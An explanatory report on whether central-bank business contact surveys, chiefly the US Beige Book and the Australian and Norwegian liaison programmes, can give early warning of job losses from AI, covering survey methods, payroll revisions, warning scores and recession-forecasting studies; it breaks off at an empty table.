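# Business contact surveys as early warning of job losses from AI

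## What contact surveys and regression estimates measure

Central banks regularly ask firms about hiring, pay, prices and demand, because official statistics come out late and don't give the reasons behind the numbers. They do this through contact surveys, which are programmes of interviews or questionnaires with a network of firms and community organisations. The best-known example is the Beige Book, a summary of business conditions that the US Federal Reserve publishes eight times a year. A firm report is what one firm says in a contact survey about its own situation, in words or as a score.

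Some of these firms now say that AI lets them employ fewer people. In October 2025, contacts cited investment in AI as one reason for lower headcount (Saphir, *US economic activity little changed, employment stable in recent weeks, Fed says*). A year later, *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reported job losses from AI in five of the Federal Reserve's 12 Districts. Three weeks after that, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), put new payroll jobs for October at 165,000 and unemployment at 4.1 per cent. Neither figure looks like job loss, so a policymaker has to decide whether to believe the firms or the totals first.

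Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has made the case for listening to firms. "Anecdotes become data," he said in October 2025, in remarks that Saphir quoted. He said that after months of hearing one story he may suddenly hear a new one, and that such inflection points often turn up "in the conversations before you get them in the data". On a panel in September 2025, he said that anecdotes become data three, six or nine months later, according to Student Life's *WashU hosts historic panel with past and present St. Louis Fed Presidents* (2025).

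His remark can therefore be tested. If he is right, changes in what firms report should come one to three quarters before the matching changes in official figures, often enough to be useful. But his remark covers only the stories that later appeared in the data, so a fair test also has to count the new stories that never did.

### How a contact survey works

The Reserve Bank of Australia started its version, the liaison program, in 2001. Dwyer, McLoughlin and Walker (2022) explain in *The Reserve Bank's Liaison Program Turns 21* that staff invite a firm to join when they think it would improve the mix of industries and regions, and that the firm can decline. The program now has about 800 active contacts. Three-quarters are businesses and the rest are industry associations, government agencies and community groups, according to the bank's research paper *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank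 Business Liaisons* (2025). Staff speak to around 75 contacts a month, usually to an executive, and they speak to most contacts once a year for about an hour.

In every interview, staff ask the same core questions about how demand, prices, pay, headcount, other costs and investment have changed over the last twelve months, and what the firm expects for the next twelve. They also ask topical questions, which the bank reviews regularly, and a question about AI would naturally belong among these. They then write up the conversation, including the firm's own explanation of why things changed. These write-ups have averaged about 1,500 words in recent years.

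The staff then turn the words into scores from −5 to +5, where zero means no change from a year ago and +2 means a normal increase. The bank promises firms confidentiality, so it shares results only for whole industries or the whole economy. It publishes a summary in its *Statement on Monetary Policy*.

Comparing headcount with a year ago can hide a recent decline, which makes it less useful for early warning. If a firm had 100 employees last December, grew to 106 by June and has since shrunk to 103, it still gets a positive score after six months of decline, because its headcount is up on the year. The question about the coming year is more useful for detecting a change of direction.

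The Bank of England's version relies on its Agents, staff who talk to businesses around the United Kingdom. Their scores use the same scale, and where possible the bank calibrates them against about twenty years of official data. The score for employment intentions covers "both planned and possible changes" in the UK workforce over the next twelve months, according to the Bank of England's *Definitions for the Agents’ scores*. Since November 2021, a small group of specialist Agents has set each score as a whole number. Previously, the bank averaged 12 regional scores to one decimal place. Hiring could change slowly for some time before the whole-number score for the entire economy changes.

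In the United States, the published product is the Beige Book, which is mostly prose. Each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks gathers information from interviews, online questionnaires and reports from its directors, and the banks take turns writing the national summary, according to the Dallas Fed. The edition of 25 November 2026 covered conversations up to 16 November, only nine days earlier, as Liu (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *美联储“褐皮书”*.

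None of these networks is a random sample. According to the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book* page, the Reserve Banks choose their contacts, aiming for a diverse set of sources who can give accurate information. The Australian contacts are mostly medium-sized and large firms, with small ones reached largely through their associations. So if 30 per cent of contacts say AI has reduced their hiring, nobody can conclude that 30 per cent of all firms would say the same, or attach an ordinary margin of error to the figure. A change in the share from one round to the next is more informative, provided the questions and the mix of firms stay roughly constant.

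### How employment statistics are made

BLS randomly selects employers for the US payroll survey to represent each state, industry and size of employer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. The sample covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and roughly 26 per cent of all payroll jobs. Close to half of the workplaces in it have fewer than 20 employees. BLS asks how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. New firms take time to enter the sample, so BLS uses a statistical model to estimate the net effect of businesses opening and closing.

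BLS publishes its first estimate about three weeks after that pay period and revises it in each of the next two months (BLS, *Monthly Employment Situation Report*). It revises mainly because some responses arrive late. Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026), in *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, give response rates of just over 55 per cent for the first estimate, about 91 per cent for the second and above 93 per cent for the third. Once a year, BLS also adjusts the series to a nearly complete count of jobs from unemployment insurance tax records, which it calls benchmarking.

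These corrections are large compared with the monthly changes that make the news. In November 2026 BLS raised its September figure from 29,000 new jobs to 60,000. A month later it cut its combined figure for September and October from 225,000 to 147,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Benchmarking can lead to larger corrections. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the job count for March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5 per cent, eleven months later. BLS spreads such a correction evenly over the preceding year, so this one lowered each month's job change by about 72,000. By comparison, the average monthly gain in the year before October 2026 was 48,000.

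That revision was unusually large compared with the average of 0.2 per cent over the previous ten years. Pinheiro and Quinlan tested whether the pattern of revisions had changed in recent years and found no sign that it had. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives a preliminary figure for March 2026 of a modest cut of 79,000. The final figure is due in February 2027.

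Payroll estimates are also subject to sampling error. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. But BLS counts a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so the survey is too imprecise to reliably distinguish that loss from the expected gain. The reported loss is therefore compatible with the Beige Book, which nine days earlier had described employment as up slightly.

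Suppose, for illustration, that AI removes 20,000 US jobs a month. The loss would be too small to detect in any single monthly report. After a year it would reach 240,000, or about 0.15 per cent of payroll jobs, which is less than an average benchmark revision. Even a perfect count of total jobs would not show the loss if hospitals and delivery firms hired as many people as the affected employers let go. A normal total is therefore weak evidence against firms' reports of displacement, meaning the loss of jobs, or of hiring that would have happened, because AI does the work. Firms' reports about their own jobs can also be accurate when the national effect is tiny.

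The unemployment rate also misses some people without jobs. It comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households and counts only people who are looking for work or waiting for a recall from layoff, so a graduate who finds no openings and stops looking drops out of the figure. Inquisitr noted that in November 2026 the rate fell to 4 per cent while the labour force shrank by 178,000.

### Two things people call a regression

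When economists say that contact surveys do better or worse than "the regressions", they may have either of two very different exercises in mind.

A forecasting regression predicts an outcome from indicators known at the time. In its simplest form:

$$E_{t+h} = a + b\,S_t + c\,X_t + e_{t+h}$$

Here $E_{t+h}$ is employment growth $h$ quarters from now, $S_t$ is today's survey score, $X_t$ is whatever the published statistics already show, and $e_{t+h}$ is the error. If adding $S_t$ improves the predictions, the survey contains information that the published statistics lack. Economists have mostly judged contact surveys this way, including in work on the Beige Book and the US business cycle that the Richmond Fed has described. Dwyer, McLoughlin and Walker used a similar method, the Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. They found that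 Australian firms' expectations helped to predict official demand and wage growth between 2003 and 2022. Their tabulated results leave out headcount, the variable that matters most here.

A causal estimate is meant to isolate how much AI itself changed employment or hiring. A typical version compares occupations:

$$E_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta\,(A_i \times P_t) + u_{it}$$

$E_{it}$ is now employment in occupation $i$ at time $t$. $A_i$ is the occupation's AI exposure, a measure of how many of its tasks AI could do or is used for, and $P_t$ switches from 0 to 1 once the tools have spread. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between occupations, $\gamma_t$ accounts for changes that affect all of them at once, such as a rise in interest rates, and $u_{it}$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the extra change in employment in exposed occupations.

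This design has well-known weaknesses. If AI lowers hiring everywhere by the same amount, $\gamma_t$ absorbs the effect and $\beta$ is zero. If exposed occupations were shrinking for some other reason, $\beta$ includes that decline and overstates the losses from AI. A $\beta$ near zero with a wide margin of error is consistent with a sizeable loss.

A contact survey's excellent record against forecasting regressions does not show that it anticipates causal estimates. Managers can predict a fall in employment from their own order books without knowing whether AI or weak demand is behind an unfilled post, which is what a causal estimate tries to establish. A forecasting regression runs on the same day as the survey, so beating it takes real information. A causal estimate has to wait for the outcome, so firm reports will nearly always come earlier, whether or not they are right. The past record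 supports trusting firms about the direction of their hiring, but trusting their explanation for it needs separate evidence.

### How to score a warning

A turning point is the date at which a series such as employment changes from growth to decline, or the reverse. Lead time is the time between a signal becoming available and either the event itself or the event's appearance in official data. The second is longer by the publication lag, so it matters which one an author means. A nowcast estimates only the current value of something, before the official figure is out. Australian firms' own wage figures serve this purpose because the bank has them at least six weeks before the official wage index.

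The figures in the table below are invented. In this example, a central bank issues a warning whenever at least 20 per cent of its contacts say AI has reduced their hiring. The event it warns of is a fall in employment in the following quarter.

| Quarter | Contacts reporting AI-related hiring cuts | Warning? | Employment fell next quarter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | No | No | Correctly quiet |
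| 2 | 12% | No | No | Correctly quiet |
| 3 | 22% | Yes | No | False alarm |
| 4 | 15% | No | Yes | Miss |
| 5 | 30% | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| 6 | 35% | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| 7 | 18% | No | No | Correctly quiet |
| 8 | 8% | No | No | Correctly quiet |

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event. The true positive rate is the share of events that had a warning, here two out of three, or 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of uneventful quarters that had a warning, here one out of five, or 0.20. Youden's index is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.47. The index is 0 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

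These results depend on the warning threshold. A threshold of 15 per cent would catch every event but raise two false alarms, giving a Youden's index of 0.60. A threshold of 25 per cent would miss one event and raise no false alarms, giving 0.67. The index is higher at 25 per cent because it weights the two error rates equally. A labour ministry that considers a missed downturn far worse than an unnecessary meeting might reasonably choose 15 per cent.

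The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, so it does not depend on choosing one. It equals the probability that a randomly picked event quarter has a higher reading than a randomly picked uneventful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table has three event quarters and five uneventful ones, which make 15 pairs. The event quarter has the higher reading in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/15, or about 0.87.

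The time window matters as much as the threshold. Employment in the example first falls in quarter 5, two quarters after the "false alarm" in quarter 3. With a six-month window, which is consistent with Musalem's remark, that warning counts as correct. An analyst who picks the window after seeing the outcomes can make almost any signal look accurate.

Warnings are also less reliable when falls in employment are rare. With the same two rates, 0.67 and 0.20, but employment falling in only one quarter out of 20, roughly one warning in seven would be right. Slow displacement may also have no turning point, if employment in an occupation keeps growing but more slowly than it otherwise would have.

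### From plan to paper

Suppose an insurer's managers decide in January 2026 that AI will handle routine claims and that they will not replace clerks who leave. A central bank interviewer can hear about this while it is still only a plan, if the insurer belongs to the bank's contact network and is due for an interview. If the bank interviews each firm once a year, the average wait for any single firm is six months, though a bank that talks to dozens of firms every month will hear from similar insurers sooner. The insurer may also never carry out the plan, and the Bank of England's employment intentions score deliberately includes changes that are merely possible.

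The next sign is a vacancy that the insurer does not advertise. This lowers total vacancies by one, but nobody can identify the missing advertisement. In April two clerks leave, and the insurer does not replace them. Reducing staff this way is called attrition, and it involves no layoff to announce. The payroll for the period including 12 April has two fewer people.

BLS publishes its first estimate for April in early May and revises it in June and July. If the insurer is outside the sample, its two lost jobs do not directly affect those figures. Because April 2026 falls just after the March 2026 benchmark, on the usual timetable BLS will not adjust the payroll series to a near-complete count that reflects those losses until February 2028. The tax records behind these counts are available sooner, within about five months for March 2026.

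A research paper comes last because it requires enough months of data from before and after the change, a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, and a comparison group largely unaffected by AI.

Payroll data are firmer evidence than a firm's account of its plans, but they don't record the reason for a staffing decision, so researchers have to infer it. Interviewers can ask the firm directly. Its answer is an attribution, meaning the cause the firm gives, which may differ from the true cause. The answer can also come after the change has appeared in payroll data. For example, a firm may stop hiring because orders are weak and settle on AI as the explanation months later, when someone from the central bank asks. To distinguish advance warning from a later explanation, an interviewer has to ask which posts the firm intends to leave empty and record the answer before they fall vacant.

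## The US Beige Book as a recession signal

The Federal Reserve has written records of its contacts' reports going back to 1970, so economists can compare more than fifty years of firms' accounts with what happened next. They have mostly tested whether the Beige Book can identify recessions. A recession should be easier to detect than a slow loss of jobs to AI, because many industries cut back at once and economists eventually agree on the dates. If the reports could not identify recessions, there would be little reason to rely on them to detect subtler changes.

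The Beige Book began in 1970 as the Red Book, a written report that only policymakers could read. Until then, the regional Reserve Banks had passed on local business news orally at meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, according to *Do Anecdotes Matter?* (Du, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Reserve made the report public in 1983 and gave it a beige cover. It wanted the report to look inconspicuous so that nobody would take it as a preview of the committee's next decision, according to Marketplace's *The Fed's Beige Book offers a more colorful look behind the stats* (2024).

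Each edition now appears about two weeks before the committee meets, and in 2026 the editions came out six or seven weeks apart. Each contains a national summary and a separate report from every District. The Cleveland Fed's District covers Ohio and parts of three neighbouring states. According to its *Fourth District Beige Book*, the bank draws mainly on a questionnaire about topics such as staffing, costs, prices and demand. It also uses what it hears in meetings and roundtables. Economists condense a firm's answer twice before it reaches the national summary, first at the District's own bank and then at whichever bank is writing the summary.

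### Turning text into a number

Early researchers scored the text by hand. Du and colleagues recount that Balke and Petersen (2002) gave the passages on economic activity scores from −2 to 2 and found that these helped to predict growth over short horizons. In 2017 Balke and two other co-authors called hand-scoring slow and costly, and used algorithms instead. Burke and Nelson (2025), in *The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions*, reviewed research since 1998 and found agreement that the text contains real information about US growth, but disagreement about whether it improves on established forecasting tools.

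One automated method uses word lists. Gascon and Martorana (2024), in *The Beige Book and the Business Cycle*, used them to build sentiment indexes for every edition from May 1970 to October 2024. A sentiment index scores a text by comparing its positive and negative sentences or words. Word lists are easy to check, but they can misread a sentence, since "fell" is bad news about sales and good news about unemployment. A hurricane or a political crisis can also fill a report with gloomy words when no recession is coming, so Gascon and Martorana built separate indexes of such shocks to let their model allow for them. In *Quantifying the Beige Book's "Soft" Data* (2025), they argue that the Beige Book's content is more solid than economists who rank anecdotes below hard data assume.

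Most of the newer studies score whole sentences. Filippou, Garciga and colleagues (2024), in *Regional Economic Sentiment*, used FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, to label the sentences in 468 editions as positive, neutral or negative. FinBERT processes the words on both sides of a term, so it has a better chance of telling falling sales from falling unemployment. The score for a piece of text is then:

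$$S = \frac{N_{pos} - N_{neg}}{N_{pos} + N_{neg}}$$

Here $N_{pos}$ and $N_{neg}$ are the numbers of positive and negative sentences. A District report with 30 positive, 20 negative and 50 neutral sentences would score (30 − 20) / (30 + 20), or +0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The score excludes neutral sentences. A report with 3 positive, 2 negative and 95 neutral sentences would score +0.2, the same as a report with 30 positive and 20 negative sentences, although the first contains much less good or bad news. The score can also change quickly. If five of the 30 positive sentences turned negative, it would fall to zero.

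The score gives every sentence equal weight whatever its subject, so good news about the corn harvest can cancel out bad news about layoffs. It reflects the general tone of a report and does not track jobs separately. If a few firms mention AI as a reason for leaving jobs unfilled, the score will barely change.

Scores from different studies are not interchangeable, even when the studies use models called FinBERT. The version Du and colleagues use tends to give negative scores even in good times, which they attribute to the Beige Book's conservative writing style. In their model, the estimated risk of recession starts to rise only when the score falls below about −0.7, whereas an average of −0.2 is unusually gloomy on the Cleveland Fed's index.

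### How closely the tone follows recessions

The official dates of US recessions come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. Its dating committee looks for a broad decline in activity that lasts more than a few months, and it decides in retrospect, sometimes a year after a recession has begun. Researchers take these dates as the truth and fit a model that turns a sentiment score into a probability of recession. A common choice is the logit model:

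$$P(\text{recession at } t+h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,S_t)}}$$

$S_t$ is the score of the edition published in month $t$, and $h$ is the number of months ahead. The model estimates $a$ and $b$ from past recessions. Because $b$ is negative, a gloomier edition gives a higher probability. The formula keeps that probability between 0 and 1.

Filippou and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the record from 1970 to March 2024. The scores were most informative about whether the economy was in recession at the time of the edition, and less informative about three or six months later. The tone was negative in all 12 Districts in 27 of the sample's 64 recession months. From the mid-1980s until the pandemic, the estimated probability never rose above roughly 40 per cent without a recession.

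That is a good record, but Filippou and colleagues estimated the model on the same recessions that it then had to identify. A forecaster in 1990 could not have used what happened in 2008. Garciga and Mitchell (2025), in *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment*, ran a harder test that imitates the forecaster's position:

1. They estimated the model using only editions from 1970 to the end of 1984.
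2. They fed in the January 1985 edition and recorded the probabilities of recession for December, January and February.
3. They added that edition to the sample, estimated the model again, and repeated the exercise with the next edition, in March.
4. They carried on in this way until September 2025.

The best version's nowcast of the month of publication had an AUC of 0.96 and a Youden's index of 0.84. Garciga and Mitchell describe the 0.96 as comparable with the accuracy of established indexes of current business conditions, which use hard data. When they ended the test period in December 2019, before the pandemic, the AUC rose to 0.99 and Youden's index to 0.91.

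They also compared five ways of using the text. Using the national summary alone worked worst. Averaging the 12 District scores with equal weights worked best, and adding the national summary to that average gained nothing. Equal weights count Minneapolis, with about 3 per cent of the US population in 2000, as much as San Francisco, with 19 per cent. Even so, estimating a weight for each District did slightly worse in this test. Weights estimated from only a handful of recessions will partly fit chance features of those recessions.

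Filippou and colleagues had already documented why the national summary loses information. Between 1970 and 2024, its tone reflected some Districts more than others, and the Cleveland, Minneapolis, Philadelphia and St. Louis Districts had no statistically detectable weight. Since 2021 it has also been more positive than the average District report. Most journalists and officials probably read only the summary, which is the less accurate part of the document.

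The AUC of 0.96 is limited as a measure of early warning. It is calculated over months, so recognising the tenth month of a recession counts as much as recognising the first, and a signal that was always two months late could still score well. The test also covers only four recessions, one of which began with a pandemic. Four recessions are too few to estimate reliability precisely, however many months they contain.

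Garciga and Mitchell found that the best threshold for calling a recession was a probability of 26 per cent, but they acknowledge that they chose it by looking back over the whole test period. A policymaker in 1990 would have had to guess the threshold. The simulation also relies on the NBER's record of which past months were recessions, and in the middle of 2008 the NBER had not yet classified the most recent months. If the model was trained on final dates before the NBER had announced them, it had a small advantage over any real forecaster.

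The United States was in recession in only about 7 per cent of months between 1985 and 2025, so even with a Youden's index of 0.84, about two in three of the model's warnings could be false. That would happen if the model caught every recession month and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others.

### What the text adds to other indicators

Policymakers already have bond yields, share prices and professional forecasts. Burke and Nelson asked whether the Beige Book improves on the financial indicators. For recessions within three or six months, their comparison model used the S&P 500 share index's return over the past year, the current term spread and its value six months earlier. The term spread is the gap between ten-year and three-month US government debt yields, and it tends to shrink or turn negative before recessions. For recessions within twelve months, they used the term spread and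 the excess bond premium, which is the extra return investors demand on corporate bonds beyond what expected default risk explains.

They summarised the 12 District scores with principal components analysis, which finds the combination of several series that captures as much of their joint movement as possible. The combination weighted every District almost equally, so it closely resembles the Cleveland Fed's simple average. It accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the District scores.

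The table shows how well each model fits the historical record, measured by a pseudo R-squared, where higher numbers mean a closer fit. The figures come from the *Appendix to Current Policy Perspectives 25-15* (2025).

| Recession within | Beige Book only | Financial indicators only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.719 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| 6 months | 0.647 | 0.768 | 0.758 |
| 12 months | 0.537 | 0.644 | 0.709 |

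The Beige Book predicts recessions nearly as well as the financial indicators at three months but falls further behind at six. Adding it to the financial indicators barely changes the overall fit at three months. The District scores remain statistically significant at that horizon, but their estimated effect more than halves once the model includes the financial indicators. So the two sources contain much of the same information. Burke and Nelson suggest that both reflect things like expected profits and business confidence.

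Burke and Nelson found a clearer benefit when they estimated the models on roughly the first third of the record and predicted the rest. With a three-month horizon, the combined model detected the 1990 recession, which the purely financial model missed, and it raised fewer false alarms. They did not run this test at six months because the text already looked redundant at that horizon. At twelve months, adding the text made the model less likely to signal a recession. This removed a false alarm in 1995 but delayed the signal for the recession that began in December 2007, which the financial indicators alone had predicted well in advance.

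These results depend partly on how Burke and Nelson turned probabilities into warnings. They used Gascon and Martorana's rule, which signals a recession only when the probability reaches 50 per cent in two consecutive months that have an edition. The signal ends when the probability falls to 25 per cent or less. Requiring two high readings filters out isolated ones, but delays the warning by the six or seven weeks until the next edition. The rule also dates the start of the recession to the first reading, so a chart based on it shows the warning one edition before anyone could have acted on it. Burke and Nelson report that other reasonable thresholds did not change the ranking of their models.

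Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the Federal Reserve Board, compared the Beige Book's text with a different set of indicators. Using quarterly data from 1980 to 2019, they started with a simple model containing the previous quarter's economic growth and added one indicator at a time. They scored each resulting model by the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better.

| Indicator added | Recession in the same quarter | Recession in the next quarter |
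|---|---|---|
| Yield spread | 75.2 | 97.4 |
| Professional growth forecasts | 70.0 | 97.4 |
| Tone of economic news | 50.9 | 72.0 |
| Tone of the Beige Book | 37.8 | 60.9 |

The Beige Book was the best single addition in both columns, and it remained statistically significant when the model included all four indicators. This is stronger support than Burke and Nelson found. However, Du and colleagues did not include share prices or the excess bond premium, and their figures come from fitting past data.

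Such a model can be very sensitive to changes in tone. In their version for the same quarter, a fall of 0.1 in the sentiment score multiplies the odds of recession by about 18, which would raise a 2 per cent chance of recession to about 27 per cent. This sensitivity is useful when the tone collapses at the start of a recession, but it produces false alarms when the tone falls for some other reason.

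The text was less useful for predicting ordinary changes in growth. When the score rose from −0.5 to +0.5, current growth was 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points higher at an annual rate. But once the model included news and professional forecasts, the Beige Book score had no statistically significant relationship with growth in the next quarter. Outside the estimation period, adding the text reduced errors in estimating current growth by between 1 and 20 per cent, but with only about 20 quarters to compare, most of these improvements could not be distinguished from chance. Du and colleagues conclude that the Beige Book may be worse at identifying a slowdown than a recession. Gradual displacement of workers by AI would look more like a slowdown, so the Beige Book may be less able to detect it.

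They also made an index of trouble in the labour market by counting the terms "unemployment", "hiring freeze", "job loss", "payroll reduction" and "layoff". It often spiked shortly before unemployment peaked, and they suggest it could serve as an early warning. But unemployment peaks near the end of a wave of job losses, when most of the people affected have already been out of work for some time. The list also has no term for attrition, so the index would miss an employer that leaves posts empty unless someone called it a hiring freeze. A contact who reported "no layoffs" would also raise the count.

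The District reports mostly reflect the national economy, so they are probably of limited use for detecting job losses concentrated in a few regions. Du and colleagues compared the tone of each report with growth in that District from 2002 to 2023. After they removed lasting differences between Districts and changes common to the whole country, tone still had a statistically significant link with local growth, but it explained only about 3 per cent of the remaining variation.

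### The recession of 2007 to 2009

The NBER announced in December 2008 that the expansion had peaked in December 2007. The recession therefore had no official start date for its first year, while the Fed published the Beige Book on its usual schedule.

Two months before the peak, the Federal Reserve's *National Summary* (2007) of 17 October described growth in all 12 Districts, though at a slower pace than in August. Most Districts reported shortages of workers. Firms outside property and construction worried that tighter credit might affect them, but few had seen much evidence of it. The *National Summary* of 28 November 2007 reported slower activity in seven Districts. Builders were laying people off in many areas, but labour markets overall were still relatively tight.

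The first edition after the peak gave little warning that the expansion was ending. The *National Summary* of 16 January 2008 reported that activity had "increased modestly" from mid-November through December. Seven Districts reported slight increases and three reported slowing. Labour markets remained relatively tight, although housing-related firms were cutting staff. The contacts may have described conditions accurately, since December was by definition the high point of the expansion.

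Official figures already looked worse. Unemployment had risen to 5 per cent in December, as FloorDaily's *Beige Book Reports Recent Modest Economic Growth* (2008) reported on the day the edition appeared. The New York Sun's *Federal Reserve's 'Beige Book' Does Not Indicate Recession* said the report seemed to conflict with recent data on retail sales and employment. If what firms describe shows up in the data three to nine months later, as Musalem says, they should have reported trouble with hiring before those figures came out. In late 2007 they reported it mainly in construction and housing.

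The change came in the *National Summary* of 5 March 2008, which used information collected up to 25 February. Two-thirds of the Districts reported softening or weakening activity. Firms in eight Districts were hiring more slowly, and several Districts reported more layoffs, shorter hours or hiring freezes. The summary does fit Musalem's account in one respect, because financial firms had widely announced plans for layoffs before the people affected had started looking for work. A large employment agency in New York had seen no noticeable rise in the number of job candidates.

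Later editions gave a mixed picture rather than a steadily worsening one. The *National Summary* of 16 April 2008 opened by describing nine Districts as slowing and most labour markets as weakening, but its section on labour markets described employment as little changed on balance. In the 11 June summary, activity remained generally weak, but five Districts called it stable or little changed. The July summary reported that the pace of activity had "slowed somewhat", with five eastern Districts weakening. A careful reader that summer could reasonably have expected either a slump or just a sluggish year.

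Burke and Nelson found that statistical models with a three-month horizon also detected this recession only after it had begun, though adding the Beige Book to the financial indicators led to earlier detection. The twelve-month model that gave advance warning used no Beige Book text.

The March edition came out almost nine months before the NBER's official announcement, and Gascon and Martorana found that their model could typically date turning points far ahead of the NBER. The NBER is easy to beat, though, because it aims to settle the dates for good and has no reason to hurry. An early-warning system is better judged against the monthly jobs figures and the financial markets. On this occasion, the unemployment rate signaled trouble before the Beige Book did, and financial indicators did so even earlier.

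An official who had recognised the recession in March 2008, its third month, would have been too late to forecast it but could still have gained a lot by acting, because it lasted until June 2009.

### False alarms since 2021

The record then got much worse. Garciga and Mitchell found three spikes in the estimated probability of recession, in November 2022, in October and November 2023, and in April 2025, but no recession followed any of them. Each spike went well above their 26 per cent threshold, and the Cleveland Fed's *Model based on Beige Book text predicts a 24% chance of recession* (2025) put all three above 50 per cent.

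The model's earlier false alarms were close to recessions. One came shortly before the recession of 2001, and several came as the economy was emerging from recession in 2009. A policymaker who acted on them would have started support slightly early or continued it slightly too long. The false alarms of 2022 and 2023 were not near any recession.

Only the latest of the three has an obvious cause. The US government announced a package of new tariffs on 2 April 2025, three weeks before the edition came out, and the tone dropped sharply in all 12 Districts. Contacts were reporting a real shock and their anxiety about it, but the recession that the model signalled did not come. Gascon and Martorana's shock indexes are meant to allow for political events of this sort.

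To explain the other two, Garciga and Mitchell examined how the tone of the reports, measured by the average District score, varied with economic growth, unemployment, inflation, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate and an index of economic policy uncertainty. Before 2021, the tone tended to be better when growth was stronger and worse when inflation was higher. After 2021, neither had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of interest rates became five times as large. Policy uncertainty, which is also associated with a worse tone, was unusually high and volatile.

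Their explanation is that business leaders had become gloomy about borrowing costs, policy and the unusual post-pandemic economy, while output kept growing. The average score from June 2022 to October 2025 was −0.2, from which a model trained on earlier decades would have predicted much weaker growth. This explanation is plausible and matches consumer surveys from the same years. But the period after 2021 contains fewer than 40 editions, a small sample for separating five influences. The link with growth may have weakened without disappearing. Garciga and Mitchell also note that their results show correlations and do not establish what caused the gloom.

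Another possibility is that contacts were partly right about hiring. BLS's large benchmark revision later showed that the payroll estimates available in early 2025 were too high, so firms that sounded pessimistic in 2024 and early 2025 may have been closer to the truth about jobs than the first official figures. The recession warnings would still be wrong, but a test based only on recessions can count a report as a false alarm even if it was informative about employment. A fairer test of early warning for job losses would compare what firms said about headcount with the revised payroll figures, and none of these four recent studies does that.

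Changes to the warning rule might have avoided some of the false alarms. The spike of April 2025 would probably not have triggered a rule that requires two high readings in a row, if it lasted only one edition. Combining sources may also help. Between late 2022 and late 2023, Burke and Nelson's model with both the Beige Book and financial indicators raised fewer false alarms than the one with financial indicators alone, even though the Beige Book text alone was giving false alarms in that period. This can happen when the errors in two signals differ.

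The more recent readings are ambiguous. Garciga and Mitchell's model gave a 24 per cent chance that the economy was in recession in October 2025, just under their threshold. Du and colleagues found that the probability in their model had risen somewhat by the end of that year. In the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2026) for March, seven Districts reported growth, and the number with flat or declining activity rose from four to five. The low unemployment of late 2026 does not look like a recession, although the NBER announces recessions late, so the lack of an announcement proves little. Job growth had been weak, however, and a recession model has no category for an economy that keeps growing while hiring very few people.

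## Norway's Regional Network and employment forecasts

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, has compared what firms say about headcount with later job figures, which the recent Beige Book studies did not do. Its contact survey, the Regional Network, records firms' answers about staffing as numbers, so economists can compare them with official statistics without first scoring text.

Norges Bank set up the Regional Network in autumn 2002. By 2017 it had around 1,500 contacts, including firms, local authorities and hospitals (Brander, Brekke and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluation of the regional network*). It covers the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas production and overseas shipping but includes the firms that supply the oil industry. It leaves out farming, forestry, power generation and most of central government. The bank publishes the names of the firms it has interviewed over the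 past year, but not their individual answers.

### How a staffing plan becomes a number

Interviewers follow a standard guide. In the version that Brander and colleagues reproduce, interviewers ask each contact how the number of full-time equivalent employees has changed over the past three months and how the contact plans to change it over the next three. They also ask whether a labour shortage would limit output if demand rose.

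They place each answer about employment on a scale from −5 to +5, where −5 means a cut of around 5 per cent or more. Each point represents roughly 1 per cent of staff, so a firm that goes from 200 employees to 196 scores −2. The bank averages the scores for each industry in each region, then combines them using weights based on Statistics Norway's regional accounts.

Asking about changes over three months detects a recent decline sooner than the Australian comparison with a year earlier. But the scale is coarse for both large and small changes. A firm that dismisses half its staff gets the same score as one that dismisses 5 per cent. If a firm with 300 employees leaves one post empty, its workforce shrinks by a third of a per cent, which an interviewer would probably record as no change. Such attrition would show up only if it reached a few posts per firm within a quarter.

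Norges Bank publishes the network's results quickly. For the first round of 2026, it held interviews from 2 February to 5 March and published the results on 19 March (*Minor changes in growth prospects*, 2026). In 2017 the network's results were available nine to ten weeks before the national accounts for the same quarter.

### The 2017 evaluation

Brander and colleagues at Norges Bank compared the employment scores with growth in mainland employment over the 44 quarters from 2006 to 2016. The correlation between expected and actual employment growth was 0.84 in the quarter of the interview and 0.83 in the next quarter. Firms' expectations for the next quarter differed from actual growth by an average of 0.22 percentage points and were not systematically too high or too low.

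They then estimated forecasting regressions. The simplest one for the next quarter was:

$$\Delta E_{t+1} = 0.08 + 0.77\,S_t$$

Here $\Delta E_{t+1}$ is the percentage change in employment next quarter, and $S_t$ is the change firms expect over the next three months. If firms on average expect to cut staff by 1 per cent, the equation predicts a fall of about 0.7 per cent.

The table compares this equation with equations that use other surveys. The adjusted R-squared is the share of the variation in employment growth that an equation explains, with a penalty for each extra indicator.

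| Forecast of employment growth | Adjusted R-squared | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
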